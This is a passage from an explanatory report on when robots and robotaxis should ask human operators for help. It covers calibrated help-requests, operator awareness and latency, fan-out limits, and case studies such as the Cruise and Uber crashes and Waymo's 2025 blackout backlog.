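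The guarantee applies only to scenarios like those in the calibration set, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen may ask for help too rarely in another. The 90% success rate is an average over all scenarios, and the rate on difficult ones may be lower. The proof that the robot will complete its task also assumes that the person always helps correctly. If the robot asks for help in half of all scenarios and the person gives one wrong answer in 20, the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 87.5%.

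KnowNo also does not account for the loss L. It counts one failure whenever the correct option is missing from the list. If the list has two or three options, the robot asks, and the person can halt it before any harm is done. If the list has only one, the robot carries out the wrong action without asking. The count is the same whether the robot chose the wrong drawer or put metal in the microwave. An owner who cares about the difference would need a stricter target for dangerous tasks, or a rule that the robot must always ask before certain actions.

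### Learning from earlier requests

In practice, many robots use much simpler rules, such as sending an alert when they have barely moved for some time. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tried to learn a better rule from records of earlier missions. They point out that previous methods had the robot ask for help when it was uncertain, when its performance was likely to drop, or when it might be about to do something irreversible. In terms of the calculation above, these methods estimate p or L but mostly assume that the operator will be useful.

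The new method uses *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The learning was *offline*: it used recorded data, so the robot did not have to try out bad requests on real operators. The team took data from 134 missions in a simulated tunnel-like environment, expanded it with a model of how operators behave, and turned it into more than 99,000 short sequences. At each moment, the software uses the robot's recent speed, position changes and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate the value of continuing and of asking. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an operator would help.

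The robot earned 1 point when it explored new ground and lost 1 when it did not. If it asked for help and the operator's help led to progress, it earned between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground it covered. If the help led to no progress, it lost 1 point. When it asked and nobody responded, it lost 1 point if it managed alone and gained 1 if it stayed stuck. Training on old records can make rarely tried actions look better than they are, so the team used a technique that penalises such overestimates.

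In the simulator, the researchers compared the learned rule with three others. The simplest sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground in 10 seconds. Another used the two learned predictions directly, so the robot asked for help when it was likely to make little progress alone and help was likely to be useful. The third was LinUCB, a standard method that learns which action works best in a given situation but does not plan ahead. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 232 square metres using the learned rule, 224 using LinUCB, 219 using the prediction-based rule and 199 using the simplest rule. With simulated novices, it explored 217 square metres using the learned rule and between 190 and 206 using the others.

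A stuck robot may free itself, so the team also tested whether help made any difference. They replayed each of 40 moments from the simulations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This directly supports the premise that a person would do better, although the interventions came from a model of operators.

In the field test, twenty participants, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three 10-minute sessions. They placed waypoints to guide the robot when it needed help, but they also had to check the objects it detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

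| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned rule than with the simple one. Recovery after an alert was about three seconds faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more or find the alerts significantly more useful. The field test left out LinUCB and the rule based on predictions, so it does not show that reinforcement learning is needed. In the simulator, the learned rule's advantage over LinUCB in explored area was only about 3% with experts and 5% with novices.

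A more important limit is that the robot's reward included no penalty for damage, and it could only continue or ask, not stop. Jiang and colleagues have shown that a robot can learn when help would speed up its exploration. A stuck robot can detect its problem after it happens, but a vehicle approaching a ditch has to detect the danger beforehand, and there would be few records of serious accidents to learn from.

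### Is stopping always safe?

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why stopping is less simple than it seems when a robot is unsure and nobody can help. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024).

A robot can't rely on a person's help when it has less than a second to act, because no one can read a request and answer it that quickly. A remote operator could not have helped a driverless Cruise car once a pedestrian was thrown into its path. The car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side when a traffic light turned green, while the pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the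 Cruise car's path. She landed about 0.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. According to Exponent, the car would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her. It started half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Its software was carrying out a pullover, a maneuver Cruise had designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

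Exponent traced this decision to two errors. First, the software misjudged where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the last known positions of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. Second, the car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

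The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A side camera captured the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but did not identify them. One wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's movement. The car finally stopped because differences in wheel speed suggested a mechanical fault, not because it had detected a person.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the Cruise robotaxi should have waited for remote assistance before moving after the collision. Staff at Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. This person could see more than the software, and waiting a few seconds for help would have done little harm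 compared with the injuries it might have prevented. The car did not wait because its software had already misclassified the collision.

It is less certain that the assistants would have made the right decision. Investigators could not interview them, and Koopman notes that Cruise first classed the crash as minor because its remote assistance staff had described it that way. But an operator could have told the car to stay where it was without understanding the whole scene. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

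A robot can avoid this kind of mistake by following a rule that applies however confident it is, such as never moving after a collision until a person has looked. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the crash. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

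Staying still would have been the better choice, so the crash is poor evidence against it. The crash shows that reaching a minimal risk condition can be dangerous, because the car has to move and needs to know what is around and beneath it. Cruise had reason to want its cars to clear the road, because they had already been heavily criticized for blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency services. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

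Staying still or braking to a halt can be dangerous in other circumstances too. Several of the researchers behind the construction-site example had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking this way could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle can minimise risk only if it considers its surroundings when deciding how to stop. A car that has just hit something should usually stay where it is, while one that loses its connection in moving traffic may need to slow down gradually or leave the lane.

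## How much can an operator know about a distant robot?

A robot's request for help is only useful if the person who answers it understands the scene better than the robot does, and distance makes this harder. *Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Riley, Murphy and Endsley, 2006) lists what the operator of a remote vehicle needs to know: where the vehicle is, what it is doing, how this serves the mission, whether the whole system is healthy, and how the surroundings affect it. Someone standing beside the vehicle could see most of this at a glance, but a remote operator has only the sensor data that the link carries and the screen displays.

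### What does not reach the screen

The most obvious loss is field of view. Many robots send their operators only video, and *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) compares this to looking through a "soda straw". The operator cannot easily tell how close the robot is to a wall beside it or what is behind it.

A flat picture also hides depth. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots. One had tried to guide a robot as it opened a door in a mock nuclear disaster, but misjudged a distance and made several useless movements.

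A driver normally feels the slope of the ground and any contact with obstacles, but a remote operator does not. Some interviewees recalled a robot that was slowly climbing a rocky slope when its operator, who found the steepness hard to judge from the display, took over and forced it upwards. The robot rolled over and broke the drone on its back. Another operator kept trying to get a robot through a narrow doorway without realising that it had caught on the frame, though anyone pushing it by hand would have felt the resistance.

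Sound can reveal contact too, if the robot has a microphone and the link carries the audio. One of Cruise's remote assistants heard the bumps in the San Francisco crash.

A camera does not show an operator what a robot is about to do. In aircraft manufacturing, a worker who shared jobs with a robot thought it had broken down because it was not moving, but it was planning. The worker then did things the robot had not predicted, which disrupted the process. The worker was in the same room as the robot, so being close to a robot is not enough to know what it will do next.

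Much of the early evidence came from search-and-rescue robots. Drury, Scholtz and Yanco (2003), in *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions*, analysed data from a competition for such robots. They distinguished what people know about a robot's activities from the information the robot has about their commands. Riley and colleagues report that most of the navigation problems observed in that study came from the operators' poor awareness of the robot and its surroundings.

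Burke, Murphy and colleagues followed five operators through a 16-hour disaster response drill and analysed what they said to their teammates (*Moonlight in Miami*, 2004). The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving. They had trouble fitting the camera's view into their understanding of the site, so they asked people who were there.

Five operators and one competition are a small sample, and the robots were primitive by today's standards. But the results suggest that better driving software would have solved only part of the problem. Nielsen and colleagues report Murphy's estimate that improving a rescue robot's navigation without improving the operator's awareness would shorten a mission by at most 25%.

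### Putting the video on the map

Operators' displays usually put the video, the map and the robot's status in separate windows, and the operator has to work out how they fit together. If the robot is driving south on a map with north at the top, a door on the left of the video is to the right of the robot's position on the map.

Nielsen and colleagues built a display that combines the robot's map and live video for the operator. It shows a model of the robot in a three-dimensional scene drawn from the map, viewed from slightly above and behind the robot. The video appears on a panel in front of the model, and the panel swings left if the camera turns left.

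The team compared this display with separate windows in several experiments. In one, eight people drove a real robot around cardboard boxes in a laboratory more than 700 metres away. They took an average of 270 seconds with the combined display and 553 with separate windows, and had 6 collisions with the combined display and 83 with separate windows. In another, 60 visitors to a science museum drove a simulated robot around a room. Nine of the 30 who used the combined display failed to finish, compared with 17 of the 30 who used separate windows, usually because those 17 drove into a wall and got stuck.

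Giving operators more information did not always help. In a simulated maze, adding video in a window separate from the map slowed people down, perhaps because it drew their attention away from the map. Adding video to the combined display did no harm there. In a real building, people did best when the combined display showed both the map and the video.

The benefit was smaller when the main task was searching. Eighteen people used a real robot to look for objects among piles of cardboard and Styrofoam. They identified each object about 10% faster with the combined display, but they did not find significantly more objects or finish significantly sooner. This suggests that the display mainly helped people drive the robot.

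How much an operator can know also depends on the robot's map. In the simulations, the map came from perfect information, which no real robot has. If the map leaves out a ditch, the combined display will mislead the operator, and only the video offers a separate check.

### How experienced operators lose track

Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with robots in search and rescue, farming, mining, manufacturing, crafts and surgical training. From these accounts, the researchers identified five ways in which an operator's awareness can differ from what the task requires. They call one of these "SA latency", but the table uses "delay" to distinguish it from the latency of the link.

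| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The operator never notices that the robot needs help | A robot went into a concrete ditch while the operator was attending to another robot |
| Delay | The operator notices too late | Two robots tried to pass each other in a narrow tunnel while the operator was busy with another screen |
| Inaccuracy | The operator believes something false | An operator sent a robot back to a door that had been open earlier, but it was now closed |
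| Incompleteness | The operator knows only part of what matters | One source of information fails, and the operator cannot decide what to do |
| Excess | The operator keeps track of more than the task requires | An operator who does not trust a capable robot watches everything it does and gets tired |

Eleven of the 16 people described acting too late, and 11 described doing the wrong thing because they had misunderstood the situation. Nine described missing something altogether, but the true number may be higher, because people cannot report what they never noticed. None of the 16 considered themselves novices, and 14 worked in robotics research or engineering, so these were not just beginners' mistakes.

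Too much awareness can also be a problem, because an operator who tries to know everything all the time may have no attention to spare when it matters. All 16 people said that the awareness they needed changed during a mission. They needed more on difficult ground or when the robot was in danger, and less when it was doing a familiar job well.

Giving the robot more independence usually reduced what the operator had to know. The exception was a system, used by two of the people, in which both the robot and the operator could change how much the robot did by itself. The operators had to notice each change the robot made and judge whether it was right. If they disagreed with a change, they and the robot could end up switching control back and forth.

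A separate experiment shows how much experience matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Five were experienced, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and 11 were novices. Everyone watched the same recording of the robot until they intervened. They could intervene once per tunnel, by setting a waypoint. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

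Novices intervened earlier, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to free itself, and their waypoints were better at directing it away from the problem. The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident as experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2. (Eight of the 27 people gave no rating.)

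In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this choice.

Five experts are too few to say much about experts in general. The statistical tests also seem to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences between the groups may be less certain than they appear. Even so, the results cast doubt, at least for novices, on the premise that a person would judge a difficult situation better than the robot.

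### What a delay costs

Even a skilled operator with a good display sees events after a delay. Seven self-driving vehicle companies answered questions about this delay for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, though some gave incomplete figures. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500.

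The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, a car travels 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, 4 metres in 300 and 6.7 metres in 500.

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands take more time to reach the car. Motional reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the person and 80 milliseconds back, for a total of 380 milliseconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car driven over such a link would travel about 18.5 metres before it began to brake if the driver took one second to react to a hazard. The link accounts for 5.1 metres of that distance, about the length of a large car, because a driver inside the car would also need the second to react.

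Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the picture takes time to show the result, so the operator keeps steering and the car goes too far to the right. Operators can avoid this by driving slowly, or by making a small movement and waiting to see its effect. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla did not disclose its delays, but a car at this speed travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

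A better display can make up for some of this. Nielsen and colleagues had 18 people drive a simulated robot through mazes with delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second. They took about as long with the combined display and half a second of extra delay as they did with separate windows. The combined display reduced collisions by 84% with no delay but by only 27% with a one-second delay. In an earlier experiment, the team used *quickening*, in which the display shows the expected effect of a command at once, before the robot reports it. This works as long as the prediction is right, which is less likely on mud than on a laboratory floor.

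Latency matters much less for remote assistance, where the vehicle still controls its own movement. A person needs seconds to read a question and answer it, so another 0.3 seconds makes little difference, especially if the car is stopped. If a pedestrian steps out in the meantime, the car's own software has to brake. A delay can still matter if the answer depends on something that changes quickly, such as a gap in traffic.

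No research or federal standard has established how much latency is dangerous for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. For remote driving, the office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that 300 milliseconds of latency can be dangerous.

All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on outdated images if the guidance conflicted with reality. The senator's office doubts these assurances because of the Austin school bus case, in which the car acted on an agent's wrong answer. The office also asks whether latency was to blame. This seems unlikely, since the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out before the car requested help, and an image one second old would still have shown them. But the case does reveal a weakness in the companies'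 assurances, because a car that requests help when it can't tell whether the signals are active has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

A link can also fail completely, by accident or because an enemy jams it, and the operator then knows nothing new about the robot.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

An operator with a clear view and a fast link can still miss the moment when a robot needs help, because nothing has gone wrong for hours. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, list four factors that predict where a supervisor will look: how much something stands out, how likely an event is there, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort it takes. Events are unlikely with a reliable robot, so its operator learns that checking rarely reveals anything and may come to trust the robot too much. Some of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed said they had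 missed things because they were overconfident in the robot.

An operator's inattention can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable robot. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and its operator misses one in 20 of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours. Now suppose engineers make the robot ten times more reliable, but the operator becomes so inattentive that she misses half of its mistakes. The robot makes a mistake once every 1,000 hours, and one still goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours.

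When something goes wrong, an inattentive operator has to look up, find the problem, understand it and decide what to do. A car at 39 miles per hour travels more than 17 metres for each second this takes.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. The operator in the car was responsible for monitoring the road and the automated driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash. The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, during which the car travelled about 35 centimetres.

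The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes findings that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

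The car's own awareness was also poor. Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to Fortune (2019). WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision either. Uber was therefore relying on the operator when the software was least able to help her.

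Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the NTSB's conclusion surprising, citing evidence that people become less vigilant and respond more slowly after even short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle. On this view, the operator's inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber gave her, and calling it the probable cause puts too much of the blame on her. This is a good objection when an operator's attention gradually drifts, but it is less convincing here, because the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip and her behavior looks more like over-trust or neglect than fatigue. Even so, Uber could have expected some operators to behave this way, and it needed a way to detect it.

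The operator was in the car, with a wide view of the road and no delay on her controls, so distance did not cause this failure. A remote supervisor might be just as tempted to look away, and would have less information when they looked back.

The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues is a more recent but less direct example. The researchers had planned a failure in every tunnel, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who watches a reliable robot for a whole shift. Most of them still missed the robot's wrong choice of tunnel, which came late in the mission and did not involve getting stuck. This was probably more a failure of comprehension than of vigilance, which suggests that staying alert is not enough when a mistake looks like normal operation.

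### What helps the operator

A combined map and video helps an operator see where a robot is, but the operator also has to know what it plans to do. Senaratne and colleagues describe a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, which divides this information into three levels: the robot's current goals and actions, the reasoning behind them, and its predictions, including their uncertainty. A status line that read "planning" might have prevented the confusion in the aircraft factory. The operator on the rocky slope might not have taken over if the display had shown why the robot was moving slowly. Operators do not need all of this information all the time, and several of those interviewed complained that their displays were already too busy. Some suggested letting operators ask the robot for an explanation when they want one.

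Alerts reduce the need to watch continuously. Most participants in the tunnel experiment, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Operators still have to notice the alert, though. One person whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed was busy with another task and slow to notice a pop-up about a robot waiting for new sandpaper. A sound can help, but frequent or mistaken alerts are distracting. Operators can also slow the robots down when too much is happening at once.

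Designers could also adapt displays to individual operators. Zhou and colleagues built *Attune*, a tool that tracks a person's gaze while they watch videos of two robots. It then replays some of the moments when the person switched views and prompts them to explain why. Designers could use the answers to make a robot in trouble more noticeable to a particular operator, or the other robots less distracting. The researchers tested how well the tool describes a person's attention, but not whether it helps people catch more mistakes.

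Training can correct an operator's idea of what a robot can and cannot do. Eleven of the 16 people in the interview study said experience or knowledge of the task helped them maintain the awareness they needed, for example by recognising when to intervene. But experience takes time to build up. The experts in the tunnel experiment had used the simulator for one to five years. Training should also include failures in which the robot reports nothing wrong, because an operator who has learned to wait for alerts will otherwise miss these failures.

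## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who loses track of one robot will probably lose track of more when supervising ten. But a company saves little by removing the driver from a vehicle if every vehicle then needs its own operator, so most plans for supervised robots assign several robots to one person.

### A formula for fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple way to estimate how many robots a person can handle. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without an operator's attention. It ends when some measure of the robot's performance, such as its speed towards a goal, drops below a chosen minimum. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working properly again. *Fan-out*, the number of robots one operator can supervise effectively, follows from the two:

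fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. After helping it, the operator has 10 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough to help ten other robots for a minute each. The fan-out, or the number of robots she can supervise, is 10/1 + 1 = 11. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time (the time it can work alone) close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

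The fan-out would rise to 21 if the neglect time doubled to 20 minutes or the interaction time halved to 30 seconds. Better awareness in the robot mostly lengthens the neglect time, and a better display for the operator mostly shortens the interaction time. But the two times can affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that works alone for long periods but takes its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. A long neglect time can also be misleading, since a robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle but gets no more work done.

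### Why the real number is lower

The operator needs time to switch between robots. She has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and give the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich thought understanding the new situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If switching adds 30 seconds to each interaction in the example, fan-out falls to 10/1.5 + 1, or 7.7, so the operator can manage only seven robots.

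A supervisor also takes longer to choose which robot to attend to when there are more of them. Software can choose for her, but it may choose badly. If it always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep sending her back to one with a broken wheel, which she should abandon.

Robots also have to wait for each other. One operator can serve 11 robots without delay only if they need help in strict rotation, and in practice several may need help at once after a quiet period. In a standard queueing model, neglect and interaction times vary randomly, here around averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute. With 11 robots, the operator is busy only 84% of the time, but a robot that needs help waits more than two minutes on average. About 8.4 robots are working alone on average, instead of the ten possible with strict rotation. With seven robots, the average wait drops to about 50 seconds. The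 owner therefore has to decide how long a robot can safely wait before choosing how many robots to assign to an operator. The acceptable wait depends on the setting, since a two-minute delay matters a good deal in a traffic lane but may not in a warehouse aisle.

Fan-out also depends on the operator's judgement of the robot. If she doesn't trust it and checks on it after 5 minutes instead of 10, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6. If she trusts it too much, it may stand idle until she looks. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the operator's judgement helps determine how close the team gets to it. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both gave numbers that were too high.

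### From 14 robots to a swarm

MAGIC 2010, an international contest in Adelaide, tested fan-out almost directly. Teams of robots had to explore and map an area of 500 by 500 metres and find mock bombs. Each team could use two operators but lost points for the time the operators spent interacting with the robots. The winning team, from the University of Michigan, used 14 robots, or seven per operator, more than any other team.

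According to the University of Michigan's *U-M robot team wins international competition and $750,000*, the team's robots found 10 of the 12 mock bombs in the first two rounds, but every team struggled in the third. The judges liked a feature that directed the operators to whatever most needed their attention, which saves some of the time they would spend choosing.

DARPA's OFFSET programme later used far more robots. It aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of small drones and ground robots in cities. DARPA held six field experiments, ending at Fort Campbell in late 2021, according to its *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) estimates the workload of one team's commander in the final experiment, using an algorithm that combines five components of workload. The estimates frequently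 crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly hard experiment lasting several days. These findings can both be true if the overloads were frequent but short.

These commanders could handle so many robots because they directed them in groups. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, they worked in virtual reality and chose "plays", ready-made group actions that they could adjust slightly. If a play sends 20 drones to surround a building, the commander has one interaction instead of 20. The fan-out formula then gives the number of groups she can manage, and each group can be large.

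According to ZME Science, the need to devise new tactics or reassign tasks often overloaded the commanders more than the number of robots did. This makes the 3% figure less reassuring. Three percent of a three-hour mission is only about five minutes, but those could be the minutes when the plan has stopped working and a mistake is most likely to matter. The commanders were also trained, and the team that ran the swarm collected the data itself.

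Contractors have claimed even higher numbers. In the same final experiment, Raytheon's system let one operator control 130 real and 30 simulated drones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. This is best treated as an unverified claim about supervision, because the number of drones does not show how often the operator had to intervene or whether she would have noticed ten of them going to the wrong street.

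### What a staffing ratio reveals

Robotaxis are harder to group because each car usually has its own passenger, route and problem. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents only answer requests, so they do not each have to keep track of the surroundings of 43 vehicles.

The ratio limits how often the cars can request help. If a request takes 30 seconds, agents spend half their time on requests and all 3,000 vehicles are in service, each agent can handle 60 requests an hour. The 70 agents can then handle 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. If a request takes a minute, the limit is 0.7 per vehicle. Waymo also says that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so 4,200 requests an hour, day and night, would be about one every six miles. The true rate could be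 anywhere below this, because Waymo might keep 70 agents on duty as a reserve even if each car requested help only once a day.

Companies are often reluctant to disclose how frequently their vehicles use remote assistance. When Senator Markey's office asked, the self-driving truck company Aurora (2026) replied that the frequency "varies". It also gave no ratio of operators to vehicles.

Figures from China differ widely. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let cities approve fully autonomous taxis with remote safety officers instead of someone on board, if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. The robotaxi companies WeRide and Pony.ai report far more vehicles per person. Most of the companies' figures come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade article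 that relies on a newsletter's account of their earnings calls. Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, has a newer figure for Pony.ai.

| Operation | Vehicles per remote worker | Source |
|---|---|---|
| China's trial guidelines | 3 at most | Chinese Ministry of Transport |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony.ai | 20, then 30 | Elektroniktidningen and Huxiu |
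| WeRide in 2025 | 40, up from 10 a year earlier | Elektroniktidningen |
| Waymo in February 2026 | about 43 | Calculated from Waymo's totals |

It is unclear how ratios of 30 or 40 vehicles per person fit with guidelines that allow three. Later or local rules may differ from the trial guidelines, or the companies may be counting people who do a different job. The guidelines require safety officers who can take control of the vehicle and handle emergencies, which involves much more than answering a question.

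Elektroniktidningen treats the number of vehicles per operator as a measure of how mature the technology is. This is partly right, because a car that asked for help every five minutes could not share an operator with 40 others. But WeRide's ratio varies from 3 to 40, so the place and the stage of a service matter as well. A company can also raise its ratio without improving its cars, by letting them wait longer for an answer. Companies have a financial reason to raise the ratio. Huxiu lists Pony.ai's change from 20 to 30 vehicles per remote safety officer among the reasons the company now breaks even on each vehicle in Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

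### When the traffic lights failed

Average request rates are a poor guide to waiting times when many cars need help at once. If all 3,000 Waymo vehicles sent a request at the same moment, 70 agents working without a pause would need about 21 minutes to answer them, and the average car would wait nearly 11 minutes. A smaller surge can also cause long waits if it lasts. If requests tripled from 4,200 an hour to 12,600, they would exceed the 8,400 the agents can answer, and the queue would grow by 70 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 700 cars would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait five minutes.

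On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

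The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, wanted to know how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo did not give the total at a conference with the regulator on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo (2026) disclosed it three weeks later in a written reply to the CPUC. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo added that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals because the cars were stuck in traffic.

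Waymo says the first signals failed around noon and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

The city's records show that the disruption continued after that. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed with the CPUC, lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city says its records probably miss many incidents and that it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut.

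At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the cars and the hotline, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Emergency crews therefore had the most trouble reaching a person at Waymo when the most cars were in their way.

If all 829 cars had asked once at the same moment, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request could have cleared the queue in about six minutes. Some delays were much longer, probably for several reasons. A car that got an answer would soon reach another dark signal and might ask again. The agents also had to serve other cities, and a chaotic junction may have taken them longer than 30 seconds to understand. Smith, in his post for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping one car might achieve nothing until someone moved the car in front. Axios' *Power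 outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which may have prevented some cars from reaching an agent. In its own explanation, Waymo mentions only the backlog.

Limited awareness explains only part of this failure. The cars recognised most of the dark signals and handled them correctly. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Requests from a few cars create little work, but the workload rises quickly when hundreds of cars send them at the same time. Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of software, according to Fortune (2025). That seems mostly right, although Waymo also chose to have a car wait at an intersection until someone answered. Aurora says its trucks would instead pull safely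 off the freeway if nobody responded.

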